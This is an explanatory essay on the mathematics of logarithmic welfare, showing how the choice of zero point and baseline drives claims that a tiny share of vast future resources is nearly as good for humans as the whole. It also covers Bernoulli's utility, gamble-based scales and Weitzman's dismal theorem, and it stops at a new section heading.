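# Zero points and baselines in logarithmic welfare, and what a small share of vast resources is worth

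## The claim that a tiny share is nearly as good as everything

Logarithmic welfare is the assumption that multiplying a person's resources by a given factor always changes their welfare by the same amount. Economists often use it for ordinary incomes, because an extra thousand dollars matters more to a poor household than to a rich one. When the resources are vast, it may imply that a person who receives one ten-thousandth of them is almost as well off as a person who receives all of them. Whether that follows depends on which outcome is given the value zero and which state gains and losses are measured from, and the logarithm doesn't determine either.

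The consequence matters for an argument in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, where Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider how humans might live alongside super-beneficiaries, artificial minds that are superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. Such minds might think thousands of times faster than people, or cost far less to keep alive. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: policy A gives humans all resources, policy B gives super-beneficiaries all of them, and policy C gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%.

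For a total utilitarian, who adds up the welfare of all beings, they estimate that C is about 99.99% as good as B. From an ordinary human perspective, they write, C may also be "90+%" as desirable as A. Each side would get most of what it wants under C. They find it attractive to reduce the chances of both A and B in exchange for a greater chance of C, either as a hedge against moral error or simply as realpolitik.

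The utilitarian percentage is easy to reproduce. If twice the hardware runs twice as many happy minds, welfare is proportional to resources, and losing 0.01% of the resources reduces welfare by 0.01%. The human percentage is harder to reproduce because Shulman and Bostrom state no utility function (a formula that turns resources into welfare) and no zero point. The one reason they give for it is the astronomical wealth that digital minds would make possible, many orders of magnitude above present totals. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, repeat the three policies and the figure, but they don't state a utility function or zero point there either. The "may" and the plus sign suggest that the figure is a rough guess, and anyone who wants to check it has to reconstruct it.

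The 90% figure may not be Bostrom and Shulman's whole view. In the same list of propositions, they tentatively suggest some minimum shares for a good outcome, including one quadrillionth of all accessible resources for each person and, with a weaker case, about 10% for humanity as a whole. For eight billion people, the per-person minimum adds up to 0.0008% of all accessible resources, less than a tenth of what policy C gives. The 10% minimum is a thousand times what policy C gives. But if policy C's 0.01% is already at least 90% as desirable as the whole, raising it to 10% can add at most a tenth of the value of the whole. Either the case for 10% depends on something other than how well people live, or the 90% figure is too high.

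### Bernoulli's logarithm

A natural way to reconstruct the figure is with a logarithm. The argument for using one goes back to a Latin paper of 1738 by the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, available in English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954). Bernoulli imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that pays twenty thousand ducats or nothing, with equal probability, so on average it pays ten thousand. He thought the poor man would do well to sell it for nine thousand, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. The average payout alone cannot justify both choices, so Bernoulli valued things by their utility, the benefit a person draws from them in his or her own circumstances.

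He then supposed that wealth grows in tiny steps, and that each step adds utility in inverse proportion to what the person already has. To justify this, he compared two people whose finances differ only in the unit of currency. One has a fortune of 100,000 ducats and a yearly income of 5,000 ducats, and the other has the same numbers of half-ducats. A half-ducat means as much to the poorer person as a ducat does to the richer one, so a gift of one ducat brings the poorer person twice as much utility as it brings the richer one.

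This argument falls short of a proof because it assumes that someone with half as much wealth as another person lives the same life at half the scale, although a loaf of bread costs them both the same. Bernoulli proposed the rule as a hypothesis likely to hold for many people, and he allowed exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who has two thousand ducats and needs two thousand more to buy his freedom.

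In modern notation, with x for resources and U for welfare, a small gain dx adds

dU = k dx / x,

where k is a constant. Adding up all the small gains between a starting amount x₀ and x gives

U(x) = k ln(x / x₀).

The natural logarithm ln(x/x₀) is the number of times x₀ must be multiplied by e (about 2.72) to reach x. The constant k only sets the size of the unit. With k = 1, welfare is measured in log units, and one log unit is the welfare added when resources grow by a factor of e.

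A rise from $500 a year to $1,000 adds ln 2, or 0.69 log units, to welfare. A rise from $40,000 to $80,000 adds the same amount, and so does one from $40 million to $80 million, though the largest of these raises is 80,000 times the smallest. A tenfold rise adds 2.30 log units at any level.

The formula also supports Bernoulli's judgment about the ticket. On a logarithmic scale, an even chance of two outcomes is worth their geometric mean, the square root of their product. A man with 100 ducats who keeps the ticket ends up with either 100 or 20,100, and the geometric mean is about 1,418. The ticket is therefore worth about 1,318 ducats to him, and he is much better off selling it for nine thousand. A buyer who pays nine thousand breaks even in expected utility if his fortune is 49,500 ducats and gains if it is larger.

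The remaining symbol, x₀, is the amount of resources at which U equals zero. In Bernoulli's version it is whatever the person owns at the moment, so gains come out positive and losses negative. Nothing in the derivation requires that choice. Moving x₀ adds the same constant to every value, as two arbitrary choices of x₀ show:

| Resources per year | Welfare if x₀ = $1,000 | Welfare if x₀ = $10,000 |
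|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0 | −2.30 |
| $10,000 | 2.30 | 0 |
| $100,000 | 4.61 | 2.30 |
| $1,000,000 | 6.91 | 4.61 |

Every step down the table adds 2.30 in both columns. But the person with $100,000 has two thirds of the millionaire's welfare in the middle column and half in the right-hand column.

### Why giving up 99.99% looks cheap

The endowment is all the resources to be divided, stated per person, and the share, f, is the fraction of it that humans receive. In policy C, f is one ten-thousandth. Receiving this share instead of the whole endowment lowers each person's welfare by ln 10,000, or 9.21 log units, regardless of the endowment's size. A larger endowment increases how much people would gain over present resources by receiving all of it, but it doesn't change the loss from policy C.

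*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) puts the number of reachable stars at 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰, so the endowment may be dozens of factors of ten larger than what people have now. Receiving only a ten-thousandth of it would give up four of those factors, which looks like a small loss by comparison.

Bostrom and colleagues make a similar case for much smaller fortunes. If the world economy grew by a factor of 50 to 75, about six doublings, 5% of output would be enough to pay every person alive $40,000 a year. They suggest that in a really extreme case it might not matter much whether a super-rich state gives away 0.1%, 1% or 10% of its output, as long as it gives something, because a small fraction of vast wealth can almost fully satisfy many values that have diminishing returns.

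Maxing out, however, implies a ceiling, and a logarithm has none. On a logarithmic scale, the recipients' step from 0.1% to 10% is worth 4.61 log units however rich they already are. The distinction goes back to a letter of 1728, quoted by Bernoulli, in which the Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer tried out a ceiling, treating any sum above 2²⁴ ducats (about 17 million) as no better than that sum. Cramer also tried a square root, which has no ceiling and under which forty million ducats bring twice the satisfaction of ten million. The claim for policy C is nearly trivial if there is a ceiling and the share reaches it, but judging the claim takes more information if welfare is logarithmic.

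A similar, earlier claim drew an objection to reasoning in fractions at all. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a machine that could convert the accessible universe into pleasure, and proposed reserving the Milky Way for humans and animals. By converting a hundred billion other galaxies, the machine would still achieve a "nearly-as-great good (in fractional terms)". Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, replied that the decision affects only the Milky Way, so the other galaxies are irrelevant. Within the Milky Way, the choice might be between 10²⁴ thriving beings and 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. He likened the fractional argument to excusing a murder because seven billion other people remain alive. He nevertheless shared Bostrom's preference for reserving the Milky Way, and admitted that the argument might seduce him too.

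Häggström was defending the impersonal side of the bargain, but the point also applies to the human side. Getting a high percentage of a very large good can still mean a very large loss.

### The missing zero

A fall from $400 million a year to $40,000 is a loss of 9.21 log units, and so is a fall from $40,000 to $4. The first takes a person from immense wealth to present affluence, meaning the resources of an average person in a rich country today, about $40,000 of consumption a year or 10 kilowatts of primary energy. After the second, the person starves. Below $4, each further division by ten takes off another 2.30 log units, with no lower limit, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Cramer's square root avoids both problems, since its lowest value is zero, at zero resources.

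Bernoulli avoided the problem by counting food, clothing and the capacity to earn among a person's possessions, even a beggar's talent for begging. A beggar who would give up begging for no less than a hundred ducats therefore has a hundred ducats. Nobody then has nothing "unless he starves to death", and a person who stakes an entire fortune on a game is a simpleton, however large the prize. This was good enough for merchants and gamblers, but it doesn't work for comparing policies A, B and C, because policy B leaves humans with exactly nothing. That outcome might seem the obvious zero for the scale, but it is the only one for which the formula gives no number.

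A percentage comparison needs a zero point. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Ben Lynn, in *Daniel Bernoulli's Utility*, uses the two temperature scales to explain why the constants in the logarithmic formula are unimportant. Lynn is right about choices, because someone who prefers $100,000 to $10,000 will do so whatever the value of x₀. Shulman and Bostrom note the same freedom in standard utility theory, where adding a constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by a positive one, changes no decision. But adding a constant does change "90+% as desirable", so that figure depends on a zero that must come from outside the formula.

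The zero of welfare is the outcome given the value 0, and comparisons such as "90% as good" or "twice as good" have meaning relative to it. The baseline is the state from which one counts gains and losses. Bernoulli's formula uses present wealth as both, but they can differ. If the zero of welfare is set at $400 a year, purely for illustration, a person with $400,000 a year has 6.91 log units of welfare, whatever the baseline. That person has gained 2.30 units if the baseline is a former income of $40,000, and lost 2.30 if it is a promised $4 million.

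The zero of welfare could be set at subsistence, the least consumption that keeps a person alive, or at neutral consumption, where a year of life is neither better nor worse for a person than no life. Neutral consumption may be below subsistence. Present affluence could also be used as the zero, or as a baseline. Each zero gives a different retained fraction, which is the welfare of having the share divided by the welfare of having the whole endowment.

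The claim also assumes that the human population stays fixed. If humans instead used extra resources to add people at an unchanged, worthwhile standard of living, total human welfare would grow in proportion to resources, as it does for the super-beneficiaries, and 0.01% of the resources would bring 0.01% of the welfare. The asymmetry that makes policy C look so good for both sides arises because the number of digital minds is allowed to grow while the number of humans is held fixed.

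The other assumption is that people divide the human share equally. Lynn gives the case of Smith, who has $1, and Jones, who has $10,000. Their average wealth is about $5,000, but their average logarithmic welfare is the same as if each had $100. Compared with an equal split, the unequal division lowers their average welfare by 3.9 log units, more than two fifths of the loss from giving up 99.99% of the resources.

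We cannot safely assume that cosmic resources will be divided equally. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes a scenario in which today's distribution of wealth hardens into permanent property rights over those resources. Some people buy up other people's galaxies, leaving a permanent underclass that is rich by 2026 standards. The post's author would be grateful for that future overall but does not accept this inequality as a default. A member of the underclass has gained relative to a baseline of life in 2026 but lost relative to a baseline of an equal share of the galaxies.

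## Decide whether the claim is about a difference, a ratio or a gamble

On a logarithmic scale, the ratio between two people's welfare depends on the currency unit. If one person has a billion dollars and another has $50,000, the natural logarithms of their fortunes in dollars are 20.7 and 10.8, so the billionaire comes out about 1.9 times as well off. In cents, the logarithms are 25.3 and 15.4, and the ratio drops to about 1.6. In thousands of dollars, the ratio is 3.5. In units of $100,000, the poorer person has half a unit, the logarithm of a half is negative, and the billionaire comes out about minus 13 times as well off.

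Taking the logarithm of a number of dollars sets x₀, the resources at which welfare is zero, at one dollar. Counting in cents moves it to one cent. The billionaire is exactly twice as well off as the person with $50,000 only if x₀ is $2.50, because $50,000 is 20,000 times $2.50 and a billion dollars is 20,000 times $50,000. The two fortunes differ by 9.90 log units in any currency.

### What a change of zero leaves alone

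Multiplying a welfare scale U by a positive number a and adding a constant b gives a new scale, V = aU + b. The difference between two outcomes on the new scale is a times the old difference, because b cancels. Dividing one difference by another cancels a as well, so ratios of differences don't change. But the ratio of two levels, V(x)/V(y), equals (aU(x) + b)/(aU(y) + b), where b doesn't cancel. Adding any nonzero constant therefore changes the ratio between any two unequal levels.

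A scale like this, whose zero and unit can both be chosen freely, is an interval scale. Celsius and Fahrenheit are also interval scales, and the rise from 10°C to 20°C is twice the rise from 10°C to 15°C on either one. Mass and length are measured on ratio scales, which have a natural zero, so only the unit can be chosen freely.

In *The Sum of Well-Being*, the philosopher Jacob Nebel (2023) explains that one rod is twice as long as another if it matches two copies of the other laid end to end. A ratio scale of welfare would need some counterpart to laying things end to end. Nebel considers joining stretches of a life, joining whole lives, and combining the basic facts that make lives good or bad. Each proposal requires controversial commitments about what is good, and Nebel is unsure whether any of them is worth accepting.

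Nebel's *Ethics without numbers* (2023) applies the point to comparisons between people. The numbers can show that one person is twice as well off as another only if both people's welfare is measured on the same ratio scale, and Nebel thinks no stronger kind of scale is plausible for welfare. Even a ratio scale leaves a puzzle, which Nebel takes from the economist Amartya Sen. If every number doubles, everyone may be twice as well off, or someone may have halved the unit.

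Sen's work from 1970 onwards gave welfare economics its standard way of handling such questions, which is to ask what information about welfare a comparison uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes three kinds of statement:

- A level comparison ranks one person's welfare against another's, or against the same person's in a different outcome.
- A unit comparison gives the ratio of one gain or loss to another.
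- A zero comparison states whether someone's welfare is above, at or below zero.

If everyone's welfare number rises by the same constant, all level and unit comparisons stay the same, but zero comparisons may not.

Roberts (2006) observes in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that an economist who has only levels and differences of welfare cannot tell whether a society lives in abject poverty or in unlimited riches, a distinction most people would consider important. On a logarithmic scale, a fall from immense wealth to present affluence can be as large a loss as a fall from present affluence to starvation. To say that only the second fall ruins a life, one has to compare welfare with a fixed point or give up the logarithm. Roberts describes this point as an independent norm. Setting the norm at zero turns the interval scale into a ratio scale and makes it possible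 to judge whether adding people to a population is an improvement.

### Deriving the retained fraction

The retained fraction compares the welfare of having the share with that of having everything. It is a ratio of levels, so it needs a zero. With E for the endowment per person and f for the share, the welfare of having the whole endowment is

U(E) = ln(E/x₀).

A person with the share has resources fE, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

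U(fE) = ln(fE/x₀) = ln(E/x₀) − ln(1/f).

Dividing the second line by the first gives

retained fraction = 1 − log(1/f) / log(E/x₀).

The base of the logarithm no longer matters, because changing it multiplies the top and bottom of the ratio by the same number. In base ten, log(1/f) is the number of tenfold steps that people give up, and log(E/x₀) is the number of tenfold steps from the zero point to the whole endowment. With a share of 0.01%, people give up four steps, so if there are N steps in all, the retained fraction is 1 − 4/N.

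Take an endowment of $400 million a year for each person, a sum chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy. The share is then $40,000 a year, and the result depends on x₀ as follows:

| Zero of welfare (x₀), per year | Tenfold steps from x₀ to the endowment | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 5 | 20% |
| $400 | 6 | 33% |
| $4 | 8 | 50% |
| 4 cents | 10 | 60% |
| $4 × 10⁻¹² | 20 | 80% |
| $4 × 10⁻³² | 40 | 90% |

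Every row has the same two incomes and the same loss of 9.21 log units, and only the zero point, x₀, differs. If x₀ were $40,000, the share's value would be zero, and if x₀ were between $40,000 and $400 million, it would be negative.

The table could be extended indefinitely. As x₀ approaches zero, log(E/x₀) grows without limit while log(1/f) stays fixed, so the retained fraction tends to 1 for any share above zero. Setting x₀ = Ef¹⁰ always gives exactly 90%. One quadrillionth of the $400 million is less than a ten-thousandth of a cent a year, and a person with that income would starve. Yet with x₀ = 10⁻¹⁵⁰E, the formula assigns that person 90% of the welfare of someone with all $400 million.

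A bigger endowment also raises the retained fraction if x₀ stays fixed. That is presumably what Shulman and Bostrom had in mind when they based their "90+%" on astronomical wealth. But the formula depends only on the ratio E/x₀, so a high percentage can come from a large endowment or from an absurdly low zero point, and the percentage alone doesn't show which.

### Reading the fraction as a gamble

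We can give such a percentage a meaning by asking what risks a person would take. In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used gambles to build an interval scale of utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with three holidays. A traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok second and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility must then be 3/4 if Amsterdam's is set at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, or 4 if Amsterdam's is set at 1 and Cardiff's at 5.

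Bangkok looks four times as good as Amsterdam on the second scale, but that ratio is undefined on the first because it would require dividing by zero. On both scales, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, and this is the fact about the traveller that the numbers represent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences among lotteries meet a few consistency conditions, some utility function ranks every lottery by its expected utility. They also proved that this function is unique up to a positive linear change, the change from U to aU + b above.

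The retained fraction works in the same way, with the zero outcome in place of Amsterdam, the share in place of Bangkok and the whole endowment in place of Cardiff. Consider a gamble that gives a person the whole endowment with probability p and the zero outcome otherwise. Its expected welfare is

p × U(E) + (1 − p) × 0 = p × U(E).

The person is indifferent between this gamble and getting the share for certain when U(fE) = p × U(E), so p equals the retained fraction, U(fE)/U(E).

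The percentage now survives a change of zero on the scale, provided the three outcomes stay the same. If Z stands for the zero outcome, the general form of the fraction is

[V(fE) − V(Z)] / [V(E) − V(Z)],

which is a ratio of differences. One may give Z the number 0, 1 or 500. Naming a different outcome as Z is another matter, since that makes it a different gamble.

Each row of the table therefore corresponds to a choice between a certain income and a gamble. With x₀ at $400, someone whose welfare is logarithmic would be indifferent between $40,000 a year for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of $400 million a year and a two-in-three chance of $400 a year. With x₀ at $4, they would be indifferent between a certain $40,000 and a coin toss between $400 million and starvation. Many people would refuse the coin toss. If they would still refuse it after careful thought, they value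 the $40,000 share at more than half of the full $400 million, measured from starvation, and either their welfare is not logarithmic or its zero point is in the wrong place.

This reading also fits the bargain that Shulman and Bostrom favour, in which a greater chance of policy C replaces some of the chance of A (everything for humans) and of B (nothing for them). If B is the zero outcome and A and B would otherwise be equally likely, humans can expect half the value of A without the bargain, so any retained fraction above 50% makes C better for them. But if humans already had a 95% chance of A, a retained fraction of 90% would not be enough.

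This reading assumes that a person judges gambles by their expected welfare. Someone who is cautious about welfare itself, and wants extra compensation for any risk of ending up with little, will insist on a p above the ratio of welfare levels. The reading also assumes that the person is indifferent at some probability, so the zero cannot be an outcome so bad that no chance of riches could justify risking it.

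Percentages from different people's gambles don't measure a common quantity either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two travellers could have identical preferences about the three cities and all lotteries over them, even if one would love Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad option. So the human 90% and the utilitarian 99.99% under policy C are fractions of two different things. Each can help show what its own side would accept, but adding or averaging them requires some further way of comparing the two sides.

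Nebel objects to this procedure of picking a zero. Philosophers have proposed several zeros, including the value of never existing and the worst life possible in the outcomes under consideration, and John Broome, who proposed one of them, has suggested that the choice is arbitrary. If it is, Nebel argues, calling a level zero doesn't make it zero welfare, just as calling the freezing point of water zero doesn't remove all heat from the water. The numbers would measure only how far people are from the chosen level. That is enough for a retained fraction, because the gamble needs a named outcome, but that outcome can contain welfare. "90% as good" is then short for "90% of the way up from the named outcome".

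Once chosen, the zero has to stay fixed when the options change. Nebel (2021) shows in *Utils and Shmutils* that if a planner resets it to the worst available outcome, adding a bad option can reverse the choice between two others. In the example, Ann and Bob have equally miserable lives, and the planner can benefit each of them by 1 unit or Bob alone by 3. The planner ranks outcomes by the sum of the square roots of people's welfare, which gives extra weight to the worse off. With the zero at their present welfare, helping both scores 2 and helping Bob alone scores 1.73. Adding a third option that would make both of them 100 units worse off lowers the zero by 100. Helping both then scores 20.10 and helping Bob alone scores 20.15. A retained fraction measured from the worst available option would have the same problem, because adding a bad enough option would bring the fraction for any compromise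 close to 1.

### The scale in *Better Futures*

MacAskill (2025) uses percentages of this kind for the value of humanity's whole future in *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research group Forethought. One of those essays, *No Easy Eutopia* by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, defines the scale. Extinction, meaning that the human population falls to zero with no morally valuable successor, counts as 0. A best feasible future, meaning one at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, counts as 1. A future above 0.9 is "near-best", and one above 0.5 is "mostly-great".

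Moorhouse and MacAskill define the values between 0 and 1 through gambles. A future has value p if it is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of a best feasible future and extinction otherwise. So a mostly-great future is better than a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction. A step from 10% to 20% is worth as much as one from 45% to 55%, and crossing a threshold adds no extra value. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that some reasonable moral views don't allow such numbers, for instance views on which some pairs of futures cannot be compared.

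Their definition helps show how demanding the percentages are. If a future that seems wonderful has a value below 0.6, one should hope for a gamble with a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction rather than for that future with certainty. They don't conclude that anyone should take the gamble, because imposing large risks on other people may be wrong even when the prospect is better.

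Another claim in the series compares differences, though it looks like a ratio of levels. MacAskill supposes, for illustration, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that the future will be worth 10% of the best feasible one if it does. With extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, guaranteeing survival would add 20% of 0.1, or 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as feasible would add 80% of 0.9, or 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Adding 1 to every value, including extinction's, leaves both gains the same, so the "36 times" doesn't depend on the number given to extinction. It still depends on the judgment that, if humanity survives, the expected future is only a tenth of the way from extinction to the best.

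The 0.9 that marks a near-best future matches Shulman and Bostrom's 90% only by coincidence. On the *Better Futures* scale, a future's value can depend on how many beings live in it and what kind they are, whereas the retained fraction concerns the welfare of a fixed number of humans. Separately, Moorhouse and MacAskill think it implausible that value rises logarithmically at cosmic scales.

The choice of fixed points matters more for someone who is unsure which view of value is right. In an example from Forethought, a person gives equal credence to three moral views and evaluates a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people. This future is worth 0.8 on the two views that have a ceiling on value and 0.0001 on the one that doesn't, for an average of 0.53. But averaging assumes that the step from extinction to the best feasible future is equally large on all three views,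 and nothing in the views implies that.

Moorhouse and MacAskill then compare a safe plan that would probably bring the common-sense utopia with a bold plan that has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The safe plan is easily better, and the bold plan is far worse than extinction, when extinction and the best feasible future are the fixed points. The bold plan is much more attractive under a method that compares the views in pairs.

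Anyone who averages a retained fraction from the logarithm with one from a theory with a ceiling similarly assumes that having the whole endowment instead of the zero outcome matters equally on both theories.

### Sorting claims

If the same people exist in every outcome and all of them live equally long, differences in welfare are enough. Examples are "Policy C lowers each person's welfare by 9.21 log units" and "doubling the share adds 0.69". Differences are also enough for many gambles. For a person with logarithmic welfare, an even chance of receiving 1% or 0.0001% of the endowment is worth as much as 0.01% for certain, whatever the value of x₀.

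A choice that affects who dies and when requires a zero point for welfare, because an extra year of life adds all of that year's welfare, not just an increase in it. Suppose a person with $40,000 a year can have either 10% more income for 40 years or one more year of life at $40,000. The raise is worth 40 × ln 1.1, or 3.8 log units. The value of the extra year depends on neutral consumption, the level at which a year of life is worth no more than no year at all. If that level is $400, the extra year is worth 4.6 and the person should take it. If it is $4,000, the extra year is worth 2.3 and the raise is better. Information about welfare differences between incomes can't settle the choice, because it doesn't determine neutral consumption.

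Evaluating extinction requires a zero point for the same reason, and so does comparing populations of different sizes. Nebel notes that we must know whether a person's welfare is positive or negative to tell whether adding that person raises or lowers the total.

A "percent as good" claim needs a zero even when nobody dies and the population is fixed. A "nearly as good" claim may need one too, depending on what it means. If it means that the loss is small compared with what people would gain over their present lives, it compares two differences and needs a baseline. If it means a high percentage of the whole, you can find the missing zero by asking the person making the claim which outcome they would accept a 10% risk of for a 90% chance of everything.

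## Give zero resources a value

The logarithm falls without limit as resources shrink, so economists who need a value at zero usually use minus infinity. With that value, nobody would trade even the smallest certain share for a gamble with a 99.9999% chance of the whole endowment and a 0.0001% chance of nothing.

A single person with nothing also makes a group's total and average welfare minus infinity. Suppose a million people have $40,000 a year each and one of them loses everything. Doubling everyone else's income would add about 693,000 log units, but the total would still be minus infinity. If the person instead keeps $1 a year, the total falls by only 10.6 log units, and a raise of about 42 cents a year for each of the others makes up for it. The person starves at either income, but the logarithm gives that death infinite weight at $0 and almost none at $1.

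The infinity does little harm in private bets, since it only supports Bernoulli's advice never to stake an entire fortune. By his formula, a person with a fortune w should stake at most wg/(w + g) on an even chance of winning g. For a fortune of 100 ducats and a possible gain of a million, the limit is 99.99 ducats.

Governments can't follow that advice, because they can't remove every risk of ruin. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, imagines a killer asteroid that we could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption has a utility of minus infinity, we should pay even if the chance of a collision is one in 10 to the power of a million. Nordhaus is discussing curves that bend more sharply than the logarithm. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, says that with the logarithm too, any chance of zero consumption, however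 small, makes expected welfare infinitely negative. If every available policy leaves some such chance, they all score minus infinity and the formula can't rank them.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

A related infinity caused a long dispute in climate economics. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much consumption people should give up now to guarantee one extra unit in about two centuries. The answer depends on marginal utility, the welfare gained from a small extra amount of consumption. With logarithmic welfare, marginal utility at consumption x is 1/x, so a person left with a millionth of today's consumption would value an extra dollar a million times as much as people do now. Economists can ignore such disasters only if, as disasters get worse, their probability falls faster than the value of an extra dollar rises.

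Weitzman argued that the expected value of an extra unit of consumption can be infinite, because nobody knows the true spread of possible outcomes and a finite amount of data can't rule out a very wide one. If the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve of known width, the expected value of the extra unit is finite. When people have to estimate the width, the bell curve turns into a Student's t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but gives far more probability to extremes. Suppose the probability of a disaster falls with the tenth power of its size in log units. A loss of 40 log units is then about a thousand times less likely than a loss of 20, but it makes an extra unit about 500 million times more valuable. The expected value therefore grows without limit as larger disasters are included, a result Weitzman called the dismal theorem.

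The theorem concerns marginal utility, and it applies even to square-root utility, which is finite at zero. Expected logarithmic welfare can stay finite in the same situation, because a loss of 40 log units is only twice as bad as a loss of 20. It falls to negative infinity if there is any chance that consumption will be exactly zero. Millner thinks climate models should allow for that chance. Under the damage formulas in common use, people still have some consumption even when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood.

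To get a finite answer, Weitzman cut off the utility curve at a minimum level of consumption, D, which he compared to a starvation level. Below D the individual dies, and death has a utility of 0. He derived D from the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade consumption against small risks of death. If that value is 100 times present consumption and the curve bends more sharply than the logarithm, D is about 1% of present consumption.

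Weitzman did not think the floor solved the problem. The value of a whole civilization might be much higher than 100 per person, and nobody knows how much higher. At 100, the formula implies that people would give up about 33% of their consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe, but at 1,000, D drops to 0.1% and they would give up about 83%. The floor makes the result finite, but the result still depends heavily on that value. Nordhaus is less worried and suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, since societies do tolerate tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive.

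The floor works badly with a logarithm. Weitzman's calculation, repeated for a logarithmic curve, with a value of 100, puts D at e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of present consumption, far below the level at which people starve. If the curve instead starts from zero at a realistic starvation level, it rises too slowly to make death as bad as people's choices imply.

### Three repairs

One way out is to stop the curve at subsistence and give death a value of its own. With m for subsistence,

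welfare = s + ln(x/m) for a living person, and

welfare = 0 for a dead one.

The formula is often written as s + log income − log subsistence income, where s is the welfare of someone who has just enough to live on, compared with being dead. Weitzman's floor sets s = 0, so a person who barely survives is no better off than a dead one. With any other value of s, welfare jumps at subsistence income.

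For the living, the formula is identical to ln(x/x₀) with x₀ = m e⁻ˢ, so choosing s also fixes neutral consumption. If m is, for illustration, $120 a year and s is 2.30, neutral consumption is $12 a year. Nobody can live on that, and the figure only means that even the poorest survivors have lives well worth living. If s is negative, neutral consumption is above subsistence, and the poorest survivors have lives worse than no life. The risks of death that people accept are one source of evidence about s. Whatever the value of s, policy B can now be given a value, because everyone in it has a welfare of 0.

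Another repair shifts the curve by adding a constant, c, to everyone's resources:

welfare = ln(1 + x/c).

At zero resources, ln(1 + x/c) is 0. Far below c, welfare is close to the straight line x/c. With c = $120, an income of $6 gives 0.049 and $12 gives 0.095, almost twice as much. Far above c, the 1 hardly matters and welfare is nearly ln(x/c), so $40,000 gives 5.812, compared with 5.809 without the 1. Welfare has no upper limit, but it can't fall below 0, and by a theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow that Millner cites, that is enough to give every gamble with a finite average payoff a finite expected welfare.

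The smaller c is, the more people fear having nothing. Suppose someone with $40,000 a year considers a coin toss in which tails leaves them with nothing. With c = $1, heads would have to bring $1.6 billion a year to make the toss worth taking. With c = $120, $13.4 million is enough, and with c = $10,000, only $240,000 is needed.

Millner found the same sensitivity with a shifted curve that bends more sharply than the logarithm. In his example, the value of a sure extra unit of future consumption changed by a factor of about 100 million as the shift rose from 0.4% of present consumption to four times present consumption. The result was stable for larger shifts, which Millner recommends as a reasonable choice. But a shift that large treats people who have lost everything as if they had more than four times what they consume today.

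Setting a lower limit on each person's welfare doesn't guarantee one for the total, either. Millner describes a population in which everyone's welfare is finite at zero consumption, but people fear low consumption to different degrees, with no upper limit. Their total welfare can reach minus infinity while everyone still has something to consume. The example relies on a few people with almost unlimited fear, so the problem doesn't arise when everyone has the same welfare curve.

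Subtracting a constant has the opposite effect from adding one. If people must spend m on bare necessities before anything else can improve their lives, then

welfare = ln(x − m).

With m = $120, a rise from $121 to $122 a year doubles what is left over and adds 0.69 log units, as much as doubling a large fortune. Welfare now falls to minus infinity as x approaches subsistence, where people can actually live, instead of as x approaches zero. Any gamble with a chance of bare subsistence is therefore infinitely bad. Welfare is undefined below $120, so death still has no defined value. The hidden parameter is m, and the currency unit also matters because welfare is zero at one unit above m.

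### The shift is a baseline in disguise

The shifted formula can be rewritten as

ln(1 + x/c) = ln((c + x)/c),

which is the ordinary logarithmic gain of a person who owns c and then receives x. So it assumes that everyone has an invisible allowance of c, and it counts gains from there. Bernoulli did something similar openly when he counted a beggar's talent for begging as wealth.

To see how much the allowance matters, compare lifting one person from $0 to $120 a year with raising another from $40,000 to $400,000:

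| Formula | From $0 to $120 | From $40,000 to $400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ln x | infinite | 2.30 |
| s + ln(x/m), m = $120, death = 0 | s | 2.30 |
| ln(1 + x/c), c = $120 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| ln(1 + x/c), c = $1 | 4.80 | 2.30 |
| ln(x − m), m = $120 | undefined | 2.31 |

The raise for the richer person is worth more than three times as much as lifting someone out of total destitution if c = $120, but less than half as much if c = $1. The ranking flips at a c of about $13, although nothing about either person has changed. The same decision is explicit in the formula with s, where rescuing a person from death is worth more than the raise if s is above 2.30.

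People often choose c without noticing. Adding 1 to incomes before taking logarithms sets c at $1 if incomes are measured in dollars, and at $1,000 if they are measured in thousands of dollars. With c at $1,000, the step from $0 to $120 is worth only 0.11.

### The same problem in statistics

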